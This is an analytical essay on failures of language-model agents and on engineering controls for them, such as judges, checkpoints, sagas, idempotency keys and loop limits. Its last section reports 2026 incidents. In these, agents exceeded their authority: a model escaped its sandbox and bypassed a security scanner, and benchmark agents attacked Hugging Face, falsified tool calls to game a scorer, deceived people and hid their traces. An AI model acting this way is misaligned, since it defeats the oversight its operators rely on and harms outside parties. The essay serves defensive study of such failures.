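Wang and colleagues found that content-filter crashes ended 26 of the 58 hand-built Magentic-One runs in Who&When. The crashes happened when the orchestrator called its model to update the progress ledger, and in 25 of the 26 runs the harness supplied its own final answer. The team noticed the crashes by accident and then counted them with a text search of the raw logs, so the count doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

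Who&When labels an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web surfer, as responsible for the failure in 21 of the 25 runs. The web surfer may well have made a mistake in those runs, but a method trained to reproduce these labels would learn to attribute to it an answer that it did not give.

The crashes also affect the study's other results. Of the 29 Magentic-One runs that Claude annotated, 16 ended with such an answer. Some of these agents might have used the evidence against their error if the filter hadn't stopped them, so the figures for unused evidence may overstate the agents' failure to use it.

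A monitor that tracks only agents' actions would miss these crashes, because the agents took no action. Studies of agent behaviour can miss them too. Zhao and colleagues excluded as out of scope 1,197 runs that had ended abnormally, mostly because of infrastructure or harness problems. A company that wants to know how often its agents fail needs to count such runs.

### One label, five origins

MAST's "incorrect verification" category covers runs in which an agent checks the work and wrongly approves it. Claude assigned this label to 44 runs. The faults behind them were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six corrupted handoffs between agents, four misread observations and two defective instructions.

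"Improve the verifier" is therefore poor advice unless it specifies what the verifier should check. The verifier has to trace a fact to its source to catch a fabrication, and reopen a web page to catch a misreading. In some CaptainAgent runs, the manager had passed its team a garbled version of the question, and the team's answer could be correct for that version. To catch that error, the verifier needs the user's original request. Rereading only the final answer, even more carefully, would miss all three errors.

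### Which controls could have reached the error

For each run, Claude judged which kinds of control could have detected the error and reached the affected part of the system. It could list several and marked one as the most direct.

| Control | What it would do | Could have reached | Most direct in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Read the evidence that the agent didn't use | 70 runs (74%) | 11 runs |
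| Task contract | Fix the goal, limits and acceptance criteria at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Environment check | Compare a belief with the real state before acting on it | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Stall rule | Stop or call for help when progress ends | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance record | Require a source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | Let a person veto or take over | 31 (33%) | 0 |
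| Runtime policy | Allow or block each action by rule | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | Check the result against a known requirement | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Coordination protocol | Enforce how agents hand over work | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Information-flow separation | Keep untrusted data from directing actions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | Return the agent to a saved state | 1 (1%) | 0 |

The judge's 74% is at best an upper limit, because Claude made that assessment with the whole failed run in front of it. In those cases, the evidence was in the log and a judge reading it could in principle have noticed the problem. The live monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested caught at most 29% of lost runs, though its task was somewhat different. A judge also only detects errors; someone still has to remove them, and the agents in these runs failed to do so.

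In the table, checkpoints account for only one of the 95 runs. This looks inconsistent with a separate field, where Claude judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. The figures probably differ because a checkpoint can't detect errors, so it helps only after another control has detected the error and determined how far back to go.

In 56 runs, Claude judged that restoring the agent would not have been enough because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping. If a manager gives its team the wrong question, resetting the team to the moment before it started work leaves that question in place, and the team will answer it again. Similarly, restoring a saved plan that rests on a false assumption leaves the assumption in place. In the remaining four runs, the error had spread to shared state that resetting a single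 agent doesn't reach.

This reasoning may be too pessimistic where the agent itself wrote the plan, because a language model can write a different plan the second time. Shen and colleagues restarted their agent from scratch on tasks that it sometimes solved, at the point in each failed run where their measurements favoured a restart. The new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing, although nobody had told the agent what went wrong. The team estimated that restarting wherever a model judge saw the first mistake would instead have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the judges also found mistakes in runs that were going to succeed.

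The last column of the table is more useful than the percentages for comparing the two views. The most common direct control is the provenance record, which fits the decomposition view well because a rule against storing a fact without a source can be applied to one memory entry at a time. Judges and stall rules, which depend most clearly on the run's history, are the most direct control in 25 of the 95 runs.

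The evidence on controls supports the separate-layer view, because few of them improve the working agent itself. Most require a component that the agent can't bypass, such as a contract it can't rewrite or a judge that reads what it ignored. But that component doesn't have to be new, and some of it could be part of an ordinary harness. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder needed only a harness that reported the current folder after every command.

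The runs also provide no evidence about the damage that worries many supporters of separate layers, because all the tasks were questions or programming problems in sandboxes and no run changed a shared or outside system. Once an agent has sent a payment or deleted a customer's files, neither a judge nor a checkpoint can undo the damage. Controls that block such actions in advance, such as runtime policies and human review, might therefore rank much higher in a sample of runs with real consequences.

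Wang and colleagues did not rerun an agent with any of these controls added, so the table is best read as a list of controls to test that way. It also doesn't show how much each control would disrupt runs that were going well. A judge that catches many errors may also interrupt a lot of sound work.

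## Are the remedies already known from planning, robotics and fault-tolerant computing?

Robots, databases and aircraft controllers also run in loops for long periods, and their engineers had to work out how to notice a failed step, abandon a bad plan and undo half-finished work. If the decomposition view is right, these remedies should need only modest changes to work for language-model agents. Pathak roughly agrees in *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models*, arguing that companies are relearning what operating-systems and distributed-systems engineers learned decades ago. But his examples are composites and he reports no measurements, so this section examines the remedies one at a time.

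### Checking the plan while it runs

In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a planning program for a robot called Shakey. STRIPS described each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before the robot can act), the facts the action makes true and the facts it makes false. A companion program, PLANEX, carried out the plans. Fikes, Peter Hart and Nilsson described it in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972).

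For each step of a plan, PLANEX computed which facts had to hold for the rest of the plan to succeed from there. Before acting, it found the latest step whose facts all held and performed that one. Suppose the plan is to install a package, write a configuration file and start a server. If the package and the file already exist, PLANEX would start the server. If only the file is missing, it would write the file next. If no step had all its required facts, the planner had to make a new plan.

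This is execution monitoring, and it could have helped the coding agent that built a website in the wrong folder, if someone had listed "the current folder is the project folder" as a precondition. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends a modern version, an "execution gateway" that checks the form and preconditions of each tool call. Pathak proposes checking the results too. In one of his composite examples, a network fault garbles the reply to a query about a company's software. The agent treats it as valid and files tickets about vulnerabilities that don't exist.

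STRIPS plans included the conditions they depended on, while a language model's plan is usually a list of sentences such as "update the configuration". Engineers can attach conditions to the tools instead, for example by making a refund tool require an existing charge. These conditions cover what every refund needs, but not what a particular plan depends on, such as having identified the right customer.

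PLANEX's rule also doesn't count how many times a step has been tried, which is a weakness for agents. If writing the file fails and changes nothing, the same facts hold as before, so the rule selects the same step again.

### When to reconsider

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Their simulated agents scored by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared on a grid. "Bold" agents finished their current plan before making another, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they spent less time planning, and cautious agents did relatively better when it changed quickly. Dropping a plan as soon as its target disappeared also helped.

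A language-model agent can be extremely bold, although it looks cautious because the model chooses its next action afresh in every round. The office agent from the simulated software firm chose 81 times in a row to keep waiting for a colleague it had never contacted. The model made each choice from a record full of the earlier ones, so calling it again didn't amount to reconsidering the plan.

Nowaczyk suggests that the software around the model should commit to a plan and reconsider it only after a trigger such as new evidence, a failed precondition or a risk above some threshold. For instance, the software could detect that the user has edited a file the agent is working on, then prompt the model for a new plan based on the original request. Kinny and Georgeff could vary how fast their simulated world changed and measure which policy worked best. Nowaczyk describes the same trade-off between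 stability and responsiveness but doesn't measure it.

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM, assigned the cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing to a separate manager program, with all four stages using shared knowledge. A manager that watches a group of web servers might add a server when responses slow down. Macedo notes that the aim was to let engineers design the control machinery separately from the parts it managed. A basic agent loop lacks this separation, because the same model does the work and judges its progress. Supporters of the separate-layer view want to restore the separation, so one of their main demands is more than twenty years old.

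### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes an architecture called Simplex for systems whose best controller is too complicated to verify. The complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple, well-understood controller stands by. A small piece of decision logic monitors the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover it. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, where a controller based on the older 747's control laws backs up a newer and more complex one.

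A language model fits the role of complex controller well because Simplex requires no proof about how that controller works. Nowaczyk's running example is a hypothetical agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent may propose a remedy, but a supervisor allows only reversible commands within fixed limits. If a check fails, the system falls back to monitoring, reducing power or calling a human.

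Simplex needs a trusted fallback and a known region of recoverable states. Engineers can calculate that region for an aircraft from the physics. For an agent halfway through a database migration, the obvious fallback is to stop, but that may leave half the records in the old format and half in the new, with customers unable to log in. Engineers have no equation for how far the migration can go before stopping becomes worse than continuing. The weekly spending limit is an easier case, because the program that blocks the sixth transfer doesn't have to be good at paying suppliers, and blocking a transfer is nearly always recoverable.

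### Checkpoints and sagas

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state. Brian Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975) used checkpoints in what he called recovery blocks. A program saves its state, runs a routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the test fails, the program restores the saved state and runs a different routine written for the same purpose.

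Agent harnesses can easily save files and conversations, but they often lack an acceptance test to show when the agent should go back to a saved state. They also often lack an alternative routine, so the same model starts again from the same context, whereas Randell's second routine was deliberately different from the first.

Pathak describes a further problem with workflow engines such as Temporal, which restart interrupted programs. They recover by replaying a workflow, on the assumption that the same series of actions will produce the same result. But if step six depends on what a language model wrote at step five, calling the model again may lead to a different step six. He recommends treating the agent's whole reasoning loop as a single activity within the workflow and saving its state after every tool call.

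Restoring a checkpoint can't recall an email or a payment. For work that other people can already see, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *Sagas* (1987). They were concerned with long database transactions, which blocked other users if they held their locks until the end. A saga splits the transaction into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ that take effect immediately, and gives each step *T*ᵢ a compensating action *C*ᵢ. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

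*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ  or  *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁.

Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then finds no rental car. It cancels the hotel, then the flight. The cancellations don't exactly restore the original situation, since the airline may keep a fee and may have turned away another passenger in the meantime.

In a conventional saga, a programmer writes every compensating action in advance. But an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so each tool has to come with its own compensating action. Renaming an account is easy to reverse if the harness records the old name first. A message sent to the wrong colleague can't be reversed, so the agent can only follow it with an apology.

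Wang and colleagues, who traced the 95 failed runs, list several 2026 systems that adapt these ideas. *Planarian* records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions when it rolls back. *Cordon* queues outgoing effects and checks them together before releasing them, which avoids the need for compensation but delays the work. All the listed systems still depend on how outside services behave once an effect has reached them.

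### Three assumptions that agents break

Wang and colleagues argue that agents give old problems of dependable computing a new form in three ways. For example, conventional software retries by sending the same request again, while an agent's model writes a new request.

Conventional software also treats stored data as sound if it has not been corrupted. A checksum, a short code computed from the data, can confirm that no character has changed. An agent's notes can pass this test and still be wrong. A summary may turn "not checked" into "verified", and every later copy will preserve the mistake. Restoring a checkpoint taken after the summary will bring the mistake back too. Wang and colleagues propose that a provenance record should also include when each fact was observed and which conclusions depend on it, so that if the fact is corrected, those conclusions can be corrected too. They haven't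 tested this, and it would not help if the source itself was wrong.

The third assumption is that restoring the program restores everything that matters. This problem isn't new, since databases lost that guarantee long ago, when their transactions extended to other companies' systems. But agent frameworks often keep no record of which actions have already affected outside systems. Wang and colleagues report that *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined checkpoints in five frameworks and demonstrated a double payment, unauthorised mail forwarding and a way around malware checks. *ACRFence* (2026) addresses the missing record by logging irreversible effects. After a restore, the agent either receives the recorded result or explicitly starts a new branch.

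### Paying one invoice twice

Suppose an agent has to pay invoice 2041, for $900. The bank pays, but its reply gets lost, so the agent tries again. The bank recognises duplicates by an idempotency key, a label that it will act on only once. One version of the agent's harness computes the key from the text of the request, and the other takes it from the invoice record.

| Event | Key computed from the wording | Key taken from the invoice |
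|---|---|---|
| First request: "Invoice 2041, October cleaning" | 7f3a | INV-2041 |
| The bank pays and its reply is lost | $900 paid | $900 paid |
| Retry: "October cleaning, inv. 2041" | c81e | INV-2041 |
| The bank looks up the key | New key, so it pays another $900 | Known key, so it doesn't pay again |

The key has to come from outside the model, because the model might write a different one the second time. The payment company Stripe returns the original result if a known key arrives with the same details, but rejects the request if the details differ. The reworded retry would then produce an error, which might confuse the agent even though the retry moved no money. The harness can avoid this by storing the first request and resending it unchanged. If the company pays an invoice in two instalments, each instalment needs its own key, or the bank will refuse the second.

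Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate an action in this way. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models and three production harnesses on simulated services such as billing, email and tickets, and checked each episode against a record of what the services had done. When only the reply was lost and the agent could look up whether its action had gone through, the strongest models looked first and created duplicates in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models.

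However, when the first request was still in transit, the strongest models created duplicates in 56% of episodes. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this. After a timeout, a payment request may have been lost, or it may still reach the bank 90 seconds later. The account shows no payment in either case, so the agent can't tell them apart. If it always resends, it pays twice in the second case, and if it never resends, the invoice stays unpaid in the first. Waiting helps only if someone knows how long a request can stay in transit.

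The proof applies equally to a person or an ordinary program, so the problem is old and a better model won't remove it. The old remedy also works. When Li let every write accept a key, agents used keys in 98% of episodes and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. Regenerated requests therefore do cause duplicates, but far fewer than the lack of key support in services does. When software outside the model attached the keys, 99% of episodes succeeded with no duplicates.

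Automatic retries by the software around the agent, another familiar remedy, reduced the share of episodes that succeeded without duplicates from 72% to 50%. The agents' own reports were also a poor warning, since they reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an action. The services were simulated, and the instructions explicitly asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that instruction, the weaker and faster models created noticeably more duplicates.

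A key also has no effect if the service ignores it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on twelve workflows in which the reply to a successful action got lost. Blind retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching keys to every call lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the twelve services honoured them. Those three had no duplicates. An agent-side log barely helped (52%), because it recorded that the agent had sent a request but not whether the service had acted on it.

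In further tests, Sah and colleagues interrupted multi-part changes partway through. Blind retries, keys on individual calls and the local log all failed. A key prevents a call from happening twice, but it doesn't determine how to handle a half-finished operation, which is the problem that sagas address.

### Loops with no exit

Endless loops are among the oldest faults in programming, so they are a good test of how well old remedies work for agents. In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues searched for them in 6,549 public projects that use language-model agents. Their tool analyzes a project's code without running it. It translates the conventions of eight agent frameworks into a common form, graphs which parts can trigger which others, and looks for cycles that keep calling a model or tool or keep adding to the agent's record. It then checks whether a limit covers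 the whole cycle.

This produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, narrowed them to 74, and the team confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). In one case, when the model returns an empty answer, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and asks again. It doesn't count the attempts, so if the model kept returning empty answers, the loop would continue and the conversation would keep growing.

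The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those searched. The team looked for loops that could run forever, not for runs that had done so, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents fail to stop in practice. It also leaves out loops that stay within a working limit but achieve nothing. The tool missed some unlimited loops too; reviewing the alerts from two other methods revealed seven more.

Hou and colleagues' results suggest that these loops are a more familiar fault than the team claims in calling them a new class of failure, distinct from ordinary programming loops. All 68 cases lacked an effective limit, although the main frameworks already offer one. The location of the loops is less familiar. In LangGraph and AutoGen, which account for 45 of the 68, a loop often arises from how the developer connects agents and tools, with no loop statement in the code. But when the team removed the framework-specific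 part of their detection tool, it still found 61 of the 68 loops, though false alarms rose from six to 215.

### What a step limit can't do

A step cap ends a run after a fixed number of rounds, and a budget ends it after a fixed amount of money, time or text. Both work whatever the model does, but only if they cover the outermost loop. Suppose an agent may take ten turns per attempt, and a reviewing agent sends unsatisfactory work back for another attempt. If the number of reviews is unlimited, the ten-turn cap doesn't limit the run. If the reviewer may ask for five attempts and the harness may try each model call three times, the total can reach 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 calls, even though each limit is small. A single budget shared by all the loops avoids this.

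A cap on steps limits how much a stuck run costs but doesn't help the agent finish. Suppose a task takes 30 useful steps at $0.20 each, and the agent gets stuck after step 12. With a cap of 100 steps, the run costs $20 and ends 18 steps short of the goal. With a cap of 200, it costs $40 and ends in the same place. A cap of 25 would limit the loss to $5, but it would also stop every run that was going well, since the task needs 30.

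A no-progress detector can stop the run earlier. If it fires after five rounds without change, the same run ends at step 17 and costs $3.40. The detector needs a measure of progress. An exact comparison of messages would have caught the office agent's repeated waiting, but it would miss an agent that rewords its message each time. Counting passing tests is more reliable, where tests exist. But an agent reading thirty documents before writing anything, or waiting forty minutes for a program to build, would also look stuck.

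Sometimes a single failure shows that repeating a step is useless. Pathak recommends that every tool sort its errors into those worth retrying, those not worth retrying and those that need a person. For example, a call that fails because a service is briefly overloaded is worth retrying, unlike one that is denied permission. He would put this sorting in the software around the tool rather than in the prompt, so that the agent can't reason its way into another attempt.

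After the detector fires, something has to change before the agent restarts, such as new information, a different plan or a person's answer. A new plan that keeps the old false assumption, as Magentic-One's did, isn't enough. Stopping cleanly is still worthwhile because it lets someone else take over. Macedo recommends naming each end state, such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, and never counting an exhausted budget as success. Of the fifty published loops he classified, 74% name their end states.

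### Which remedies carry over

The verdict on idempotency keys is based on controlled tests with agents, but most of the other verdicts in this table are based on how the remedy works and on designs that few people have measured.

| Remedy | Does it carry over? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Step caps and budgets | Yes | A limit that covers the outermost loop |
| Execution monitoring | If moved outside the model | Preconditions that software checks against the real environment |
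| Autonomic cycle | If moved outside the model | A monitor separate from the model that does the work |
| Idempotency keys | If moved outside the model | A key from a business record and a service that honours it |
| Checkpoints | If moved outside the model | A log of effects that have already left the system |
| Sagas | If moved outside the model | A compensating action for each tool, where one exists |
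| Simplex | For narrow tasks, if moved outside the model | A trusted fallback and a known region of recoverable states |
| No-progress detection | Only where a program can measure progress | No settled counterpart for open-ended work |
| Replanning and reconsideration | Only the triggers, if moved outside the model | No settled way to find the false belief behind a failed plan |
| Integrity checks on stored state | Only against corruption | No settled counterpart for notes that are intact but false |

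Much of what has to move outside the model, such as a key or a log, is ordinary engineering. The gaps at the bottom of the table are harder to fill with older techniques. PLANEX could test whether a door was open because STRIPS had listed that fact in a form a program could check. No program of that kind can test whether an agent's diagnosis of a bug is right, or whether an hour of reading has brought it closer to an answer. The older fields mostly left such judgments to people. If a second language model makes them instead, engineers have to measure how often it is wrong.

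## Does the planning account cover capable agents that exceed their authority?

The remedies from robotics and databases assume an agent that tries to do its task within limits but makes mistakes. In several incidents in 2026, agents planned and acted skilfully, and the problem was their willingness to exceed their authority. These cases are the hardest for the decomposition view, because better planning and tool use might have made such agents more dangerous.

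### OpenAI's persistent model

OpenAI's account of 20 July 2026 describes an internal general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, OpenAI noticed unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and suspended access.

In one incident, the model had contradictory instructions while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules tell entrants to submit results publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, but its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off outside networks, blocked the submission. It spent an hour looking for a way around the sandbox and found one.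 Earlier models had given up at this point, so this kind of failure may increase as models become more capable. An experiment could test this.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the information, and six successive record entries cited it. In this case the leaked information was a useful training technique, but a leaked customer file would have been just as hard to take back.

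In another incident, the model noticed that other systems had solved its problem and that their solutions were private. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model bypassed the scanner, and it openly described doing so in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

OpenAI presents this as a case of acceptable steps that add up to an unacceptable result, but it is an imperfect example. The scanner stopped the first attempt, and anyone who read the model's comment about evading the scanner could have spotted the problem without seeing the rest of the run.

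### Four safeguards and a replay

OpenAI made four changes before it restored limited access:

- It built new tests from the failures it had observed, since a test should resemble real runs in both content and length.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
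- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI's changes give some support to both views. The memory training treats a known fault, and the monitor is the kind of whole-run layer proposed under the separate-layer view. OpenAI introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from its account how much each one contributed.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines without a good reason, then tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, and failed only because the command timed out.

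The replay is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI didn't publish the number of situations, the share of bad actions caught or the rate of false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because a monitor that paused every session would also catch every bad action. OpenAI says the monitor's first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

The replayed runs also don't repeat exactly, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the model's choices are partly random and the team couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly. Suppose a team picks ten situations because the model misbehaved once in each, and the model misbehaves in 40% of attempts at each one. Replaying each situation once would produce about four bad runs instead of the original ten, even with no safeguards. A drop in bad behaviour would therefore mean little without a second replay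 that leaves the safeguards out. The same incidents had also guided the design of the safeguards, so the replay doesn't show how they handle a new kind of failure.

OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. But that report covers only internal use of one model. OpenAI's agents also run in evaluations, where a much larger incident had just taken place.

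### Hugging Face and the UK institute's tests

On 11 July, nine days before OpenAI published its account, hundreds of OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

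The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 of those joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

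Later that month, a smaller incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

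Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would take such actions elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Later agents also found and reused what it had left online, so the runs weren't independent.

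### Harm as a missing constraint

Supporters of the decomposition view can reply that planning researchers anticipated this problem. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent told to reduce disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files with no backups. The agent in Rahman and colleagues' study that deleted the only copy of a long experiment did almost the same thing.

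On this account, the agent plans well enough but has an incomplete goal. Weld and Etzioni therefore add two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition the agent must never break, while a "restore" constraint names one it may break along the way but should put right by the end, for example by compressing files again after searching them. Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's request, which takes priority over restore constraints.

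Let *W*₀ be the state of the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the state after the agent's *j*-th action. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every instance of the condition *C* (every file, for example) and every *j* from 1 to *n*,

if *C* holds in *W*₀, then *C* holds in *W*ⱼ.

The agent is responsible only for damage it adds. If *C* requires certain files to be private and one of them is already public, the agent doesn't have to make it private. Dont-disturb constraints also can't contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

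The planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. Suppose every file must be on disk or on a backup tape, and the planner, asked to free disk space, is considering deleting a file that isn't on tape. It can copy the file to tape first, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free space. If it finds no safe way, it refuses the request. Weld and Etzioni conclude that safe planning can be treated as a standard planning problem.

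The planning account fits part of what happened in 2026. AISI hadn't specifically told its agents not to deceive people online, because models trained to behave well hadn't clearly needed such instructions. In Weld and Etzioni's terms, a dont-disturb constraint was missing. Their rule about refusing would also have helped with ExploitGym, where the right response to an impossible task was to say it was impossible. But an agent could pass only by capturing a piece of hidden data, so an honest refusal would have counted as a failure.

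The approach is hard to apply on the open internet because someone has to write the constraints, and the list of things an agent shouldn't disturb there has no obvious end. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent has complete and correct information about its starting point, which an agent on the open internet may not have. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The agent also seems to have attacked the software project because it mistook the project for part of the exercise. A planner with the constraint "never deceive a real person" would have approved the same plan if its information wrongly described the people as part of the test.

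### Agents that knew the limit

A missing constraint can't explain the model that announced it was getting around the scanner. METR found similar statements in the Hugging Face transcripts. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. It found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted anyone.

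Better planning would not have prevented this. In Weld and Etzioni's design, the constraint is built into the search for a plan, so the planner can't return a plan that breaks it. A language model receives the constraint as text alongside its goal and can put the goal first. To give the constraint strict priority again, engineers have to put the check somewhere the model can't override it. This principle from planning therefore leads to the external layer that proponents of new assurance machinery recommend.

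An outside check also has to withstand attack by the agent. A classical planner never searches for weak points in its own checker, but OpenAI's model spent an hour doing something close to that. Computer security is a better precedent than planning because security engineers routinely design for a determined opponent. Supporters of the decomposition view could add security to their list of familiar fields, but they would then be treating the agent as a possible opponent, which is much of what supporters of the separate-layer view want.

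METR found deliberately falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, about 7%. These were small tests, and the falsified calls were meant to fool the scorer, not people. Still, a monitor that reads whole trajectories depends on an accurate record, so engineers have to keep that record where agents can't alter it.

The Hugging Face agents' planning had a flaw, however. They had already worked out the benchmark answers, but they looked for ways to fool the scorer because they believed it would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. According to METR, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

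A false assumption therefore helped cause the attack, and most lists of ordinary faults include false assumptions. Correcting this one might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents would probably still have ignored their limits and cheated less conspicuously.

Some agents did hold back. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied.

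METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. The exceptions suggest that limits have some influence on the model's choices, and training might strengthen it. Such training doesn't fit neatly into either view, because it changes what the model is disposed to do rather than how well it plans or what surrounds it. OpenAI's four changes included some training of this kind. The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, a question outside the scope of METR's own investigation at OpenAI.

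### Never given, forgotten or overridden

An agent can exceed its authority because nobody gave it the limit, because it lost the limit during the task, or because it overrode a limit it still had.

If nobody told the agent the limit, the basic remedy is to state it. This supports the decomposition view, since incomplete instructions are an old problem. An outside layer can still help where nobody foresaw the danger. For example, a network rule that allows only listed sites also blocks actions no one thought to forbid. AISI is building finer controls of this kind into its simulated networks.

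Forgetting also supports the decomposition view. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Testers need long runs to find this fault, but a team that can fix it through training doesn't need a new control layer for it.

Overriding a known limit is the best evidence for the separate-layer view, because neither a clearer instruction nor a better memory addresses it. The main incidents differ in how well they fit each cause:

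| Incident | Had anyone set the limit? | Did the agent show that it knew? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun submission | Yes, but the contest's rules contradicted it | Unclear | Conflicting instructions, then overriding a block |
| Private solutions | Yes, through the scanner's block | Yes, in its comments and reasoning | Known and overridden |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes, in the task's instructions | Often, in the transcripts that METR sampled | Known and overridden |
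| AISI's tests | Not specifically | Uncertain | Never given, at least in part |

The speedrun case shows how causes can combine. The model may have forgotten the instruction about Slack, or it may have given the contest's rules priority. Following the wrong instruction is an ordinary mistake, and when earlier models made it, nothing was posted because they stopped when the sandbox blocked them. The newer model treated the sandbox as an obstacle, although the block was a further sign that it shouldn't post outside.

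Confusion about whose instructions count may also have played a part in the Hugging Face attack. METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysing agents tagged 25 of them as acting on another agent's assignment or as part of a division of labour. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they accepted such assignments. A clear order of authority could help, and so could a harness that marks each message's source.

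The AISI case also can't be fully explained by a missing instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But in other runs, agents acted the same way even though they had the instructions needed to solve it as intended. After someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It evidently expected people to object, though it might have done the same if it thought the exchange was simulated.

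The reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its action. A more direct test would be to rerun the task several times from just before the breach, reminding the agent of the limit each time. If forgetting was the cause, the agent should stay within the limit in most of the reruns. METR couldn't have tried this on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

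### How common is each cause?

The public record can't answer this question. OpenAI chose a few examples and published no counts, and most of AISI's 19 actions came from a single agent. METR searched only 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether the Hugging Face agents knew their behaviour was unintended. It had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable.

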